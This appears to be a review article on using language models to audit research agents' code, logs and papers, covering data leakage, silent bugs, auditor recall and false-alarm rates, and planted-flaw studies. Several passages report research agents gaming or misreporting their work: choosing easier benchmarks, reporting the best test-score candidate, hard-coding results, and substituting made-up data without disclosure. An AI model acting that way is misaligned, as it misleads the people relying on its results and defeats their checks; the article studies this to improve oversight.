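# Language models as auditors of AI-written research code and experiment logs

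## What a model auditor reads, and how its accuracy is measured

A research agent is a language-model system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results. A model auditor is a language model that is given research and asked to find errors in it. Several groups now use model auditors to check agents' work, because agents produce experiments faster than people can check them.

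Suppose a research agent trains a classifier and reports 91% accuracy on the test set, the rows of data held back to measure how well the classifier handles examples it has not seen. The program finishes without an error, and its log, the output it writes while running, contains the line "test accuracy 0.91". But the code selects the test rows and then trains on the whole table, including those rows, so the 91% is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on new data.

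This mistake is usually called data leakage. It is a kind of silent bug, an error that lets a program finish and print plausible but wrong results. *Beyond Execution* (2026) points out more generally that a script can exit cleanly and print believable metrics while still breaking the rules of the experiment.

Real cases are similar. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a research agent that wrote a whole paper. Reviewers at a machine-learning workshop gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. When the agent's developers read the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. Neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions the overlap. The paper reported a negative result, so the overlap had not supported a claim of success, but the developers thought it could seriously affect the reliability of the results.

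### What a research agent leaves behind

Artifacts are the files that an experiment produces: the code, the data, the logs, the results files and the trace, which is a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, commands and command outputs. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that also stores its proposals, plans and manuscripts in a shared workspace. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for scientists who want to steer the work as it goes. The agent saves each query with the resulting report and, where there is code, a snapshot of the code, so an auditor can return to the exact state that produced a result.

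Which artifact an auditor needs depends on the error. In the 91% case, the log doesn't help because it contains only the score; the evidence is in the few lines of code that split the data. But if an agent trains twenty variants of a method and reports only the one that did best on the test set, the code for that variant may be flawless. An auditor would need the trace, or the logs of the other nineteen, to learn that they existed. This is why Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave their auditor the code and trace logs along with the finished paper. They concede that their method may not work for misuse that doesn't appear in the logs.

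The agent under audit also wrote most of the record. It can type a score straight into a script or an output template without computing it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists such hard-coded results among the ways an agent's paper can differ from its code, along with modules that exist but never run, synthetic data in place of the dataset that the paper names, and test data that leaks into training.

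A careful person could in principle catch all of this, but the volume of material makes it difficult. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of its research agent, which lasts up to 12 hours, executes 42,000 lines of code on average, spread over 166 data-analysis sessions. Reading each line for ten seconds would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks, and the logs would still be unread. The agent links every statement in its reports to a notebook or a published paper, which helps a reader check a particular statement but does little to show whether anything at all is wrong.

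The system of Tang and colleagues finished 166 papers in 417 hours, one every two and a half hours, and used roughly 130 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on each. The record itself is shorter, since many of those tokens presumably came from the agents rereading their own files. Even so, 55 volunteers working over about three weeks left 26 of the papers unreviewed. Queen and colleagues describe "millions of lines of logs and code" that a scientist would otherwise face before every decision. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, likewise justifies using a model auditor on the grounds that it works through the dozens to hundreds of tool calls in a run, with their logs and saved outputs, in minutes.

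### Reading, comparing and rerunning

To check the record, someone can have a model read it, have fixed code compare the files with one another, or have an agent rerun the experiment. These methods behave differently, as the 91% case shows.

A model that reads the data-splitting script can notice that the training set contains the test rows, because it can compare what the code does with what the report claims. But it may also miss the error or flag a correct line, and it may reach a different judgment if it reads the same files again. Shen and colleagues also point out that inspecting the code cannot establish that it produced the reported numbers.

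Comparison by fixed code is a deterministic check, which gives the same answer every time and doesn't rely on a model's opinion. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) built and measured CrossAudit, an auditing system with a typical check of this kind. Every number in a report must cite the file and passage it came from, and a short program checks that the number is there. The 91% would pass, because the log and the results file both have 0.91. Dong warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a result is right, since the check verifies only that the artifacts agree with each other.

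Rerunning the leaky script would not help much here either, because it would leak again and print something close to 0.91. A rerun tests whether the code produces the number, not whether it does what the paper describes. It tests even less when a script only rebuilds a table from saved numbers without repeating the experiment. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions such scripts.

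Many reruns never start, because the data is private or the computation too large. Shen and colleagues' system therefore sorts its reruns into Matched, Mismatched, Blocked and Not Reproduced. When they assembled repositories to test it on, they set aside those with missing code or data as unverifiable rather than counting them as inconsistent. That seems right, because an experiment that an outsider cannot run may still be sound.

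An executing auditor is a model auditor that can also run, change and probe the code. It could remove the test rows from the training set, retrain, and see how much of the 91% remains.

### From a committed file to a verdict

Suppose the 91% result goes through CrossAudit. The research agent commits its files to a version-controlled repository, which fixes exactly what is being audited. Deterministic checks run first. CrossAudit's profile for scientific work requires, among other things, that quantities have units, every input exists and every number matches its source. The result passes all the deterministic checks.

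Next, a model auditor reads the same files. CrossAudit requires the auditor to come from a different vendor than the model that wrote the work, on the premise that a model is biased when reviewing its own vendor's output. The auditor returns findings, each describing one alleged error and graded BLOCKER or ADVISORY. For example, it might report that the training set contains test rows and grade this a BLOCKER.

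A program, not the auditor, then computes the verdict in a fixed order. A failed deterministic check blocks the work regardless of the model's findings. A BLOCKER that rests on the model's reading alone, as here, either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings. Blocked work returns to the research agent, which by default gets three rounds to repair it. CrossAudit labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, but only "raised" if it came from a model.

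Other systems assign the final decision differently. In *RECLAIM* the auditor scores each run from 0 to 10 and records violations by type and severity, and fixed rules turn the score into a verdict without human involvement. At the conference STAI-X 2026, people decided both whether to send an author a request and whether to close the matter. Dong and colleagues explain the procedure with a made-up paper whose table gives errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The paper's author has declared on a checklist that one command reproduces the table to within 0.001. The auditing agent runs the command and gets 0.64 and 0.36, which are the squares of the published values, so the script apparently left out a square root. The agent drafts a request for clarification or correction, which a human reviewer must approve before it is sent. The author clarifies the metric and revises the code, the agent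 checks the new output and recommends closing the matter, and a reviewer accepts. At the real conference, an unresolved issue kept a paper out of the proceedings.

### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Scoring an auditor requires a set of items, some flawed and some sound. An item can be a single claim, a script or a whole project. The auditor flags an item when it returns at least one finding that counts. The evaluator may count any finding or only a BLOCKER.

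Recall, R, is the share of flawed items that the auditor flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real flaw, and it is what matters to the person who has to act on them. It depends on R and F and also on the base rate, p, which is the share of all audited items that are flawed. Out of N items, pN are flawed and the auditor flags pRN of those; (1 − p)N are sound and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. N cancels, and

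precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

In a hypothetical set of 100 experiments, 10 are flawed, and the auditor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 8 flawed experiments and 18 sound ones, so its precision is 8/26, or about 31%. Of the 74 experiments it does not flag, 2 are flawed. The odds that an experiment is flawed are 1 to 9 before the audit. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by false-alarm rate (R/F), which is 4 here, so they become 4 to 9.

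This is why a recall figure can't be interpreted by itself. An auditor that flags every item has perfect recall, but its flags carry no information. Its recall R and false-alarm rate F are both 1, and whenever R equals F, precision equals p, the chance that a randomly chosen item is flawed. Any auditor can move partway toward this extreme by blocking more items. Dong therefore calls a recall figure an operating point and reports it with the false-alarm rate and the other things that shift both rates: the severity that counts as a flag, the wording of the auditor's rulebook, the framing of the task, and, if a flag on any one reading is enough, the number of times the auditor may read the item.

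The base rate causes a different problem, because experimenters usually choose it and often set it at one half. Luo and colleagues built sets of 200 projects, half of them flawed, and Queen and colleagues corrupted 25 of every 50 claims. Precision measured on such a set does not carry over to a laboratory where one experiment in twenty is flawed, and neither does the popular F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. R and F are more likely to carry over, provided that the flaws and the sound work in the laboratory resemble those in the test.

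An auditor can also flag a flawed item for the wrong reason. If it objects to the variable names in the leaky script, a scoring method that checks only whether the script was flagged will count that as a catch. Careful studies therefore separately count the flags whose stated reason matches the actual flaw.

### Where the right answers come from

All of these rates presuppose that somebody knows which items are flawed. Experimenters have four main ways of knowing.

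People building a test set can plant the flaws themselves. Luo and colleagues took finished projects by research agents, changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the trace logs to match, deliberately recreating the flaw in the 91% case. Planted flaws show whether an auditor catches a known error, but not how often agents make that error or whether accidental ones are as easy to see. Items labeled "sound" also need checking, because the label may only mean that nobody planted a flaw. An auditor that finds a genuine mistake in one of these items is marked as having raised a false alarm. The CrossAudit studies of results and data addressed this by reading every flag on a supposedly clean item.

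For programs with a definite correct output, experimenters can use tests to identify defects. For general-purpose code, Dong took programs that had already passed a visible set of tests and ran a second set that the auditor never saw. Programs that failed the second set counted as defective. Tests can show that a program's output differs from the expected output without relying on anyone's judgment, but they can't show that a passing program is correct or that the specification determined the expected output. They would also be poor at detecting the fault in the 91% case, where each function may return exactly what its own tests expect and the fault lies in how the experiment uses those functions.

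People can label the items, as in *RECLAIM*, where three human graders scored the runs, one grader to a run, without seeing the auditor's score. Human labels can cover errors that nobody planted and no test reaches, but they cannot reveal an error that both the auditor and the labellers missed. Labellers also disagree with each other. The volunteers who reviewed the papers of Tang and colleagues often gave the same paper different overall ratings, though rating quality leaves more room for taste than checking whether test rows are in the training set. Because each run in *RECLAIM* had only one grader, we can't tell from its scores how often two graders would have disagreed.

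Another way to measure accuracy is adjudication, in which a judge rules on each finding after the auditor reports it. *scicode-lint* (2026), a tool that searches scientific Python code for methodological errors, used a second language model to judge its findings on published code. The judge saw the finding and the code but not the question the auditor had been answering. Adjudication shows how many flags on real work are correct, but it cannot show recall, because nobody checks the items the auditor didn't flag. A model judge may also make the same mistakes as the auditor.

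## Experiments with planted flaws

Several groups have planted flaws in finished research and counted how many a model auditor finds.

Luo and colleagues published such a test on research agents' own projects in September 2025. They had two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, work on an invented task: learn the hidden rule that accepts or rejects a string of colored shapes. As far as they knew, nothing about this task existed online, so the agents could not have memorized a good answer. They then assembled four sets of 200 projects. Each set dealt with one pitfall, and half of its projects had that pitfall:

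- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the agent tests its method on easy datasets and passes over harder or more standard ones.
- Data leakage: the training set includes the test set.
- Metric misuse: the agent reports the measures of success that flatter its method, whether or not they fit the research question.
- Selective reporting, which they call post-hoc selection bias: the agent tries several methods on the test set and reports the one that came out best.

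The agents produced some of these flaws on their own. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its dataset choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores were left out. To test for selective reporting, the experimenters gave each agent's selection step five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

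Neither agent trained on the test set in 40 runs designed to expose leakage. The experimenters also found no agent deliberately choosing the more flattering metric, so they planted leakage and metric misuse by hand.

Their auditor was Google's May 2025 preview version of gemini-2.5-flash. For each project, they gave it a prompt with one pitfall and four rules for spotting it, and asked for a yes or no with evidence. They had tuned these prompts on a small separate dataset. The auditor judged the projects from the task description and finished paper alone, and then with the logs and code as well. All figures in the table are percentages.

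| Pitfall | Recall, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Selective reporting | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| All four | 47.0 | 44.3 | 78.3 | 30.0 |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it was almost as likely to flag a sound project as a flawed one, and its accuracy was 51.4%, about the same as a coin toss. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%. A flag based on the paper alone multiplied the odds of a flaw by 1.06, and a flag based on the whole record multiplied them by 2.6. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that leaks its test data is unlikely to report the leak in its paper.

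Luo and colleagues report that Fisher's exact test gives p < 10⁻⁷ for every pitfall, which would mean that chance almost never produces such a large improvement. Their published accuracies don't support this for benchmark selection, where the auditor went from 115 correct answers out of 200 to 145. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that change, so it is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than they claim.

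### Flaws in one place and flaws spread across the record

Benchmark selection has the highest recall in the table, but the auditor also flagged 42 of the 100 sound projects in that set. One of its rules was to check whether the agent had ignored harder datasets without justification. This is a matter of judgment, and a reader looking for flaws can often find a justification inadequate.

Leakage was the easiest flaw to tell apart from sound work, and a flag multiplied the odds of a leak by 3.8. The evidence for a leak is in a few lines of code, and the first rule in the auditor's prompt was to check whether the test data had been used in training. The planted leak was also blunt, since the training set included the test set. The 83% may not hold for subtler leaks, such as when an agent uses the test data to choose its settings without training on it.

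Selective reporting had the lowest recall, 67%, probably because the evidence is spread over the logs of several experiments, as when an agent trains twenty variants and reports one. The prompt may also have made the flaw harder to find. Its first rule was to look for a test score well above both the training and validation scores, but picking the luckiest of many similar runs may not produce that gap. The printed prompt also ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. This is presumably a copying error, but if the auditor received that wording, it may explain some of the misses.

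Dong's data study (November 2026) shows the same difficulty more clearly because it varies the type of fault within the same few tables. It uses four public tables from the physical sciences, covering concrete strength, airfoil noise, power plant output and the critical temperatures of superconductors. Dong made 280 extracts of 120 rows each from these tables, and gave each extract a data card stating every column's meaning and unit. Half of the extracts were clean. The others each had one of seven faults (20 extracts per fault): mixed units, negated values, duplicated rows, a shuffled target column, swapped columns, the placeholder −999 among real values, or rounding.

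The auditor, gpt-5.6-terra, read each extract four times, and a BLOCKER on any reading counted as a flag. For comparison, Dong wrote a validator, a set of deterministic checks based on the data cards, and froze it before making any of the extracts. The validator caught 92 of the 140 faulty extracts (65.7%) and flagged no clean extracts. The auditor caught 65 (46.4%) and flagged 4 clean ones, each time reporting that the columns needed fuller descriptions. Together they caught 112 (80%), including 45 that both caught, and missed 28.

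The auditor flagged none of the 20 extracts with a shuffled target and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. In the table of concrete recipes, shuffling the target gives each recipe the measured strength of another. Most rows still look plausible, and the column keeps exactly the same values. The relation between recipe and strength is lost, but seeing this requires computing it over the whole table. A duplicated row also looks normal until one compares it with its copy, and 120 rows make 7,140 pairs. A short program can compare them all at once, whereas a model that reads the table as text has to notice the repetition. Dong concludes that the auditor missed every fault that required comparing many rows, and that reading the data is no substitute for computing over it.

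The opposite happened with mixed units and swapped columns. The auditor caught 20 faulty extracts that the validator missed, and in 18 of them it reported one of these two faults. In one of these extracts, a row described a material made of three kinds of atom whose radii spanned 135 picometers, but gave their mean radius as 1.6 picometers. The auditor objected that this was impossible, and it was right, because three radii with that spread must average at least 45 picometers. Dong had converted this one value to ångströms, a unit a hundred times larger. The validator let the row through, but a reader who compares the two columns can see the contradiction.

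A second auditor, claude-haiku-4-5, did much worse on the clean extracts. It flagged 67 of the 140, and in at least 48 of those it made a claim that the file contradicts, such as giving a wrong row count or saying that a column was missing. Here too the errors were mostly about the table as a whole, which suggests that people should use code for counting and comparing even when the auditor is otherwise good.

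### Newer auditors, and papers with more than one error

Auditors have improved a great deal since gemini-2.5-flash. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracked the change in policy evaluation, a field that estimates the effects of taxes, subsidies and laws. Between January and April 2026, the two economists' project at the University of Zurich had AI systems write 1,000 policy evaluation papers. Reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much, so the economists needed to know how far they could trust a model to do it. They drew up a catalog of errors, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and built a benchmark that measures how many of these errors an auditor detects. By September 2026 they had tested 80 auditor configurations.

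In February 2026 the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding 50% of the errors fell by a factor of roughly 90.

The 99% comes from papers with a single error each. Recall falls when a paper has more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with two errors per paper on a panel of 18 configurations that did not yet include all of the newest models. They don't claim that single errors are typical of the 1,000 papers, and they describe the quality of those papers as unknown before the scan.

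How much the fall matters depends on whether anyone audits the paper again after a repair. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting each of two errors in a paper, and the detections are independent. It will find at least one error in 96% of such papers, so very few will pass as clean, but in 32% it will find exactly one. If the writer fixes that error and nobody audits the result, the other one stays. Auditing again after each repair, as in CrossAudit, gives the auditor another chance to find the remaining error, which is now the only one in the paper.

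The 99% is not directly comparable with the 78.3% of Luo and colleagues, because the fields and kinds of error differ, and the difficulty of each error may differ too. A fair comparison would also have to match the files that the auditors received, since the logs and code alone raised the recall of Luo and colleagues' auditor by 31 points. The false-alarm rates would have to be similar as well, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so their 99% has no matching figure for false alarms. The rise from 30% to 99% within CRED is better evidence of progress, because the task presumably stayed much the same while the models changed.

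### How planting shapes the result

Planted flaws can be easier to spot than accidental ones. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, access to the logs and code widened the gap between recall and false-alarm rate most for the two flaws that had to be planted by hand, by 70 points for leakage and 49 for metric misuse. The gap widened by 30 points for benchmark selection and 33 for selective reporting.

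The result for leakage may simply reflect the fact that leaks occur in the code. But someone who rewrites the data split and edits the logs to match may also leave small inconsistencies. If only the flawed projects have such edits, an auditor could identify them from signs of editing alone. Making harmless edits of the same size to the sound projects would control for this. The 30-point gains for the flaws that the agents produced themselves suggest that the record does help an auditor, even if planting inflated the figures for the other two.

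How hard planted flaws are to find also depends on who plants them. *FLAWS* (2025) uses language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, each meant to invalidate one of the paper's claims, and takes care to avoid artifacts that would make the errors trivial to find. In November 2025, GPT 5, the best of five auditors, identified 39.1% of the errors, even though it could propose ten candidate passages per paper. Three months later, the best models on CRED were at about 83%. Newer models probably explain part of this difference, but differences between the errors very likely explain some of it too.

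An auditor can also get credit for a lucky guess. Luo and colleagues asked for evidence with every answer but calculated recall from the yes or no alone. When a prompt asks about one named pitfall, an auditor that answers at random will be credited with catching half of the flawed projects. Lucky guesses mattered little in Dong's data study, where counting only findings about the planted fault lowered the auditor's catch from 65 to 61 and the joint catch from 112 to 110. The auditor in that study had no list of faults to say yes to, so it was harder to flag a flawed project by accident.

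Naming the pitfall in advance also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. A person who audits a new project doesn't know which of the four pitfalls it has, if any, and would have to ask about all of them. Given the false-alarm rates in the table, and assuming the four answers are independent, the auditor would flag about 77% of projects free of all four pitfalls (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73). The answers are probably not independent, since a messy but sound project may attract several flags at once, but even if the false alarms overlapped completely, the rate would be 42%. Both figures are higher than the 30% average, which treats each question as a separate audit.

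The auditor's precision on these balanced sets was 72%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would be only 12% if one project in twenty were flawed. Nobody knows how often research agents in general produce flawed projects. For selective reporting, the rate may be well above one in twenty, given how readily The AI Scientist v2 followed the test scores.

The experimenters also know what they planted, and this knowledge can influence how they design the auditor. Luo and colleagues wrote both the leak and the rule requiring the auditor to check for it. Dong was responsible for both the faults and the validator. Dong froze the validator before making the extracts, so its checks could not be fitted to particular tables, but they could still reflect Dong's general idea of what tends to go wrong with data. Dong also discloses that the validator relied on a list of continuous columns that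 the data cards don't provide. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge a similar limit in CRED, whose recall figures cover only errors that fit the catalog.

While searching for leakage, Luo and colleagues found a flaw that they had not thought to plant. They had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no method could legitimately score much above 80% or 70%, and then looked for higher scores. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.48% in another. It had used a subset of the data or made up new data, rather than training on the test set, and its papers did not always mention this. Across both agents, the experimenters identified such substitutions in seven of 40 runs. The auditor experiment has no set for this flaw, although it has one for leakage, which neither agent committed.

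Tests on real errors have given lower figures, at least with older models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. Dong notes that no model tested in May 2025 found more than 21.1% of them, and over eight runs the models rarely found the same errors again. The models read published manuscripts without an agent's code and logs, so the result doesn't predict how they would do on a full record. But unlike flaws that somebody thought of and inserted cleanly, all 91 errors had already got past the authors and the journal.

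## Silent bugs in experiment code: what models find by reading

Errors in experiment code often go unnoticed because ordinary tests don't expose them. To test a function, a programmer gives it an input for which they know the right output. This works badly for experiments, whose results aren't known in advance. If a bug makes a classifier score 79% when it should score 84%, the programmer has no correct score to compare it with. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, describes deep-learning code as a numerical program whose correct output is unknown. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) adds that the correct output depends on the function, its input and the context of the call, so no universal test can catch every silent bug.

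Training can also hide a bug. It adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, and the loss often keeps falling when part of the network is broken. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2022, when developers were training the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. Some GPUs held copies of the same weights, which should have stayed identical, but a bug in an optimizer made them drift apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating a different error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

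### Five examples

Many methods work better when every column of the data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This code rescales the columns and then splits the data:

```python
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
```

The scaler computes its means and standard deviations from all the rows, including those later used for testing, so some information about the test set reaches the training set. The program should split the data first and fit the scaler on the training rows alone. The damage is often small. With 1,000 independent rows, 200 of them for testing, the mean over all rows typically differs from the training mean by only about 1.6% of a standard deviation. The difference can be larger if the test rows differ systematically from the training rows, for instance because they come from later years.

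A seed fixes a program's sequence of random numbers so that people can repeat a run exactly. *scicode-lint* reports that a published vocoder, a program that generates speech audio, accepts a seed and then ignores it:

```python
parser.add_argument("--random-state", type=int, default=42)
args = parser.parse_args()
# no later line uses args.random_state
```

A seeding bug can make two runs with the same seed split the data differently. It can also make runs with different seeds produce identical results, if another line in the program sets a fixed seed. A research agent that runs such a program with five seeds gets the same result five times, and may report that its method has no random variation.

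Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, dropout stays on until the program calls `model.eval()`:

```python
model.train()
train_one_epoch(model)
score = accuracy(model(X_test), y_test)   # model.eval() is missing
```

If dropout stays on during evaluation, the score is usually too low and changes each time the program computes it. If the code for a new method includes the call that turns dropout off and the code for the baseline does not, the new method will look better than it is. A correctly written script does not always prevent the error. Jiang and colleagues' collection of real errors includes a bug in the Transformers library itself that left dropout on during evaluation for some models.

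The next program gives images the wrong labels:

```python
images = [load(name) for name in os.listdir("images")]
labels = pd.read_csv("labels.csv")["label"]
```

Python doesn't guarantee the order in which `os.listdir` returns files, so code that pairs them with a separate list of labels may give the first image the label of the fortieth. The two lists have the same length, so nothing crashes. Accuracy falls toward chance, and the agent may report that a good method failed.

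The last bug is in the calculation of the score. Programs usually process test data in batches, and this one averages the accuracy of the batches:

```python
scores = [accuracy(model(x), y) for x, y in test_batches]
print(sum(scores) / len(scores))
```

Suppose there are 130 test examples and the batch size is 64, so the batches contain 64, 64 and 2 examples. The model gets 48 right in each of the large batches and both right in the small one. Its accuracy is 98/130, or 75.4%, but the program prints (75% + 75% + 100%)/3, or 83.3%. If the model had got the last two examples wrong, its accuracy would have been 73.8% and the program would have printed 50.0%. Each of those two examples has a weight of 1/6 in the average when it should have 1/130.

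On a large test set, the same code causes only a small error. With 10,000 examples, there are 156 full batches and a final batch of 16. If the model gets 75% right in the full batches and everything right in the last, the program prints 75.16% instead of 75.04%. An auditor can see from the code alone that the formula is wrong, but it needs the size of the test set to tell whether the mistake matters.

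### Where the evidence is

Researchers have classified silent bugs in several ways. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) sorts 77 reproducible bugs in the TensorFlow library into seven scenarios and four levels of impact, and *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* uses nine categories based on how a bug shows itself. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) summarizes a broader scheme by Humbatova and colleagues, with 92 types of failure in five main groups. For an auditor, it is more useful to sort the bugs by where the evidence is:

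| Bug | Usual effect on the score | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling before the split | Slightly too high | A few lines, or several files if the split is elsewhere |
| Unused seed | Varies between runs, or never varies | The whole program, since a call is missing |
| Dropout during evaluation | Too low and unstable | One missing line, the library's code, or two evaluations of the same data |
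| Misaligned labels | Close to guessing | The file names and labels at run time |
| Unequal batches | Too high or too low | One line, and the size of the last batch |

Finding other bugs requires knowledge of the method. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined a paper on recognizing gestures from drone video. Its dataset came from six people, and its classifier reached about 99% accuracy after a 90/10 split into training and test data. If the split was by individual frame, as Varga thinks most plausible, frames of the same person were in both sets, and the score is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on a new person. The code for such a split can be a standard library call with no error in it, so to see the problem an auditor has to know that frames of one person resemble each other.

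Varga gave the paper to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six identified this problem, so the models probably have the necessary knowledge. But Varga asked them whether the results were free from data leakage, so the test can't show whether they would raise the issue unprompted. The test also included no sound paper, so it doesn't measure how often they would raise the issue wrongly.

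Finding no bugs in an agent's scripts doesn't rule out a silent bug, because some are in files that an auditor of research code would never open. Jiang and colleagues traced 88 silent training errors to their causes and found that 32% were in the user's own code and another 32% in the framework. The rest were mostly in mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. User code probably accounts for a larger share in ordinary experiments, because 70 of the 88 cases came from issues in software repositories, where people report faults in libraries.

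### Checks that run the model

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors while a model is training. It records the library calls and the states of the model and optimizer in programs known to work, such as PyTorch's official examples. It then infers rules that hold in these recordings, along with the conditions under which each applies. One rule is that an optimizer step should change the model's weights. TrainCheck checks a new run against these rules while the run is in progress.

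TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Three monitors that watched signals such as loss and accuracy for spikes, stalls and anomalies together detected two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of training steps and a corrupted checkpoint because neither affected the training steps themselves. Jiang and Huang (2026) write in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that current practice still relies on coarse and noisy signals.

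Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, needs only a model and one batch of data. It detects dropout during evaluation by evaluating the batch twice and comparing the outputs. It detects examples that influence each other by replacing one example and checking whether the outputs for the others change. The second check exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the popular timm library. The code called `repeat` where it needed `repeat_interleave`, so it combined information from one image with parts of another, and each prediction depended on the other images in the batch. Gwardys notes that the bug was not visible in the loss or accuracy curves.

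For a broader test, Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models from families not used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs and failed 11 of the unmodified models (6%). A commonly recommended check, whether a model can overfit a single batch (learn it almost perfectly), caught only 22% of the bugs. It misses dropout during evaluation, for example, because that bug doesn't stop the loss from falling in training.

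The 78% figure is for bugs that Gwardys chose. Only 3 of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow were silent bugs within the tool's scope, as were only 3 of 18 errors from the TrainCheck collection. Gwardys considers silent bugs in data pipelines and metrics, such as misaligned labels and unequal batches, outside the scope of a model tester. TrainCheck would probably miss a leaky data split too, because the optimizer behaves normally whatever data it receives. Finding such bugs usually requires reading the code.

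### Reading the same code eight times

Dong measured how many defects a model auditor finds by reading general-purpose code. The programs were short Python functions that claude-haiku-4-5 wrote for two standard benchmarks. Dong counted as defective the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden tests, and drew 150 correct programs for comparison. Dong gave the auditor, again gpt-5.6-terra, the specification, the visible tests and the program.

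In a single reading, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Dong then had it read each program eight times and, as in the data study, flagged a program if any reading produced a BLOCKER. Together, the eight readings flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs (30.0%, with a 95% interval from 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones.

If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would catch 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60%, of the defects. They actually caught half that because they repeatedly caught the same ones. Dong's numbers imply about 94 flags on defective programs in total. Of the 33 defective programs caught, 17 were flagged by only one reading, so the other 16 received about 77 flags, nearly five each. Requiring two readings to agree in order to reduce false alarms would therefore lose 17 of the 33 catches.

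Those 17 programs also determine how much the eighth reading added. If one of the eight readings is left out at random, each of the 17 has a 1/8 chance of being missed, so the last reading added an average of 17/(8 × 110), or 1.9 percentage points. That is above the 1-point threshold Dong had set before the study for calling the curve flat, so more readings would probably have caught a few more programs.

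Eight readings would have found more defects than one, but also raised more false alarms. Dong reports the ratio of added recall to added false alarms, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% for a single reading. A flag from one reading therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by about 2.4. A flag from at least one of eight readings is slightly weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by about 1.9.

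An auditor may also flag a defective program without identifying what is wrong with it. Dong kept the text of the findings from one reading of the 110 defective programs, in which the auditor flagged nine. The two model raters judged that it had described the actual failure in five to seven of those nine, depending on how Dong combined their ratings.

### Defects that the specification never settled

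Suppose a specification asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3. A hidden test that expects 3 will mark the program as defective. But the specification doesn't say whether repeated numbers count separately, so an auditor has no good reason to object.

Twenty readings by three models, one of which had written the programs, flagged 53 of the 110 defective programs and missed 57. Dong thinks that in many of the missed cases, the specification did not settle the output that the hidden tests expected. Two model raters both judged this to be true of 44 of the 57. If they are right, much of the low recall is due to the benchmark and not the auditors.

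The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Dong did the analysis after seeing which programs the auditors had missed, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study. An earlier classification had attributed 46 of the same 57 misses to inputs that the visible tests didn't exercise. In favor of the newer labels, another research group had independently described some of the benchmark tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those tasks appeared among the defective programs, and the raters called 9 of them unsettled.

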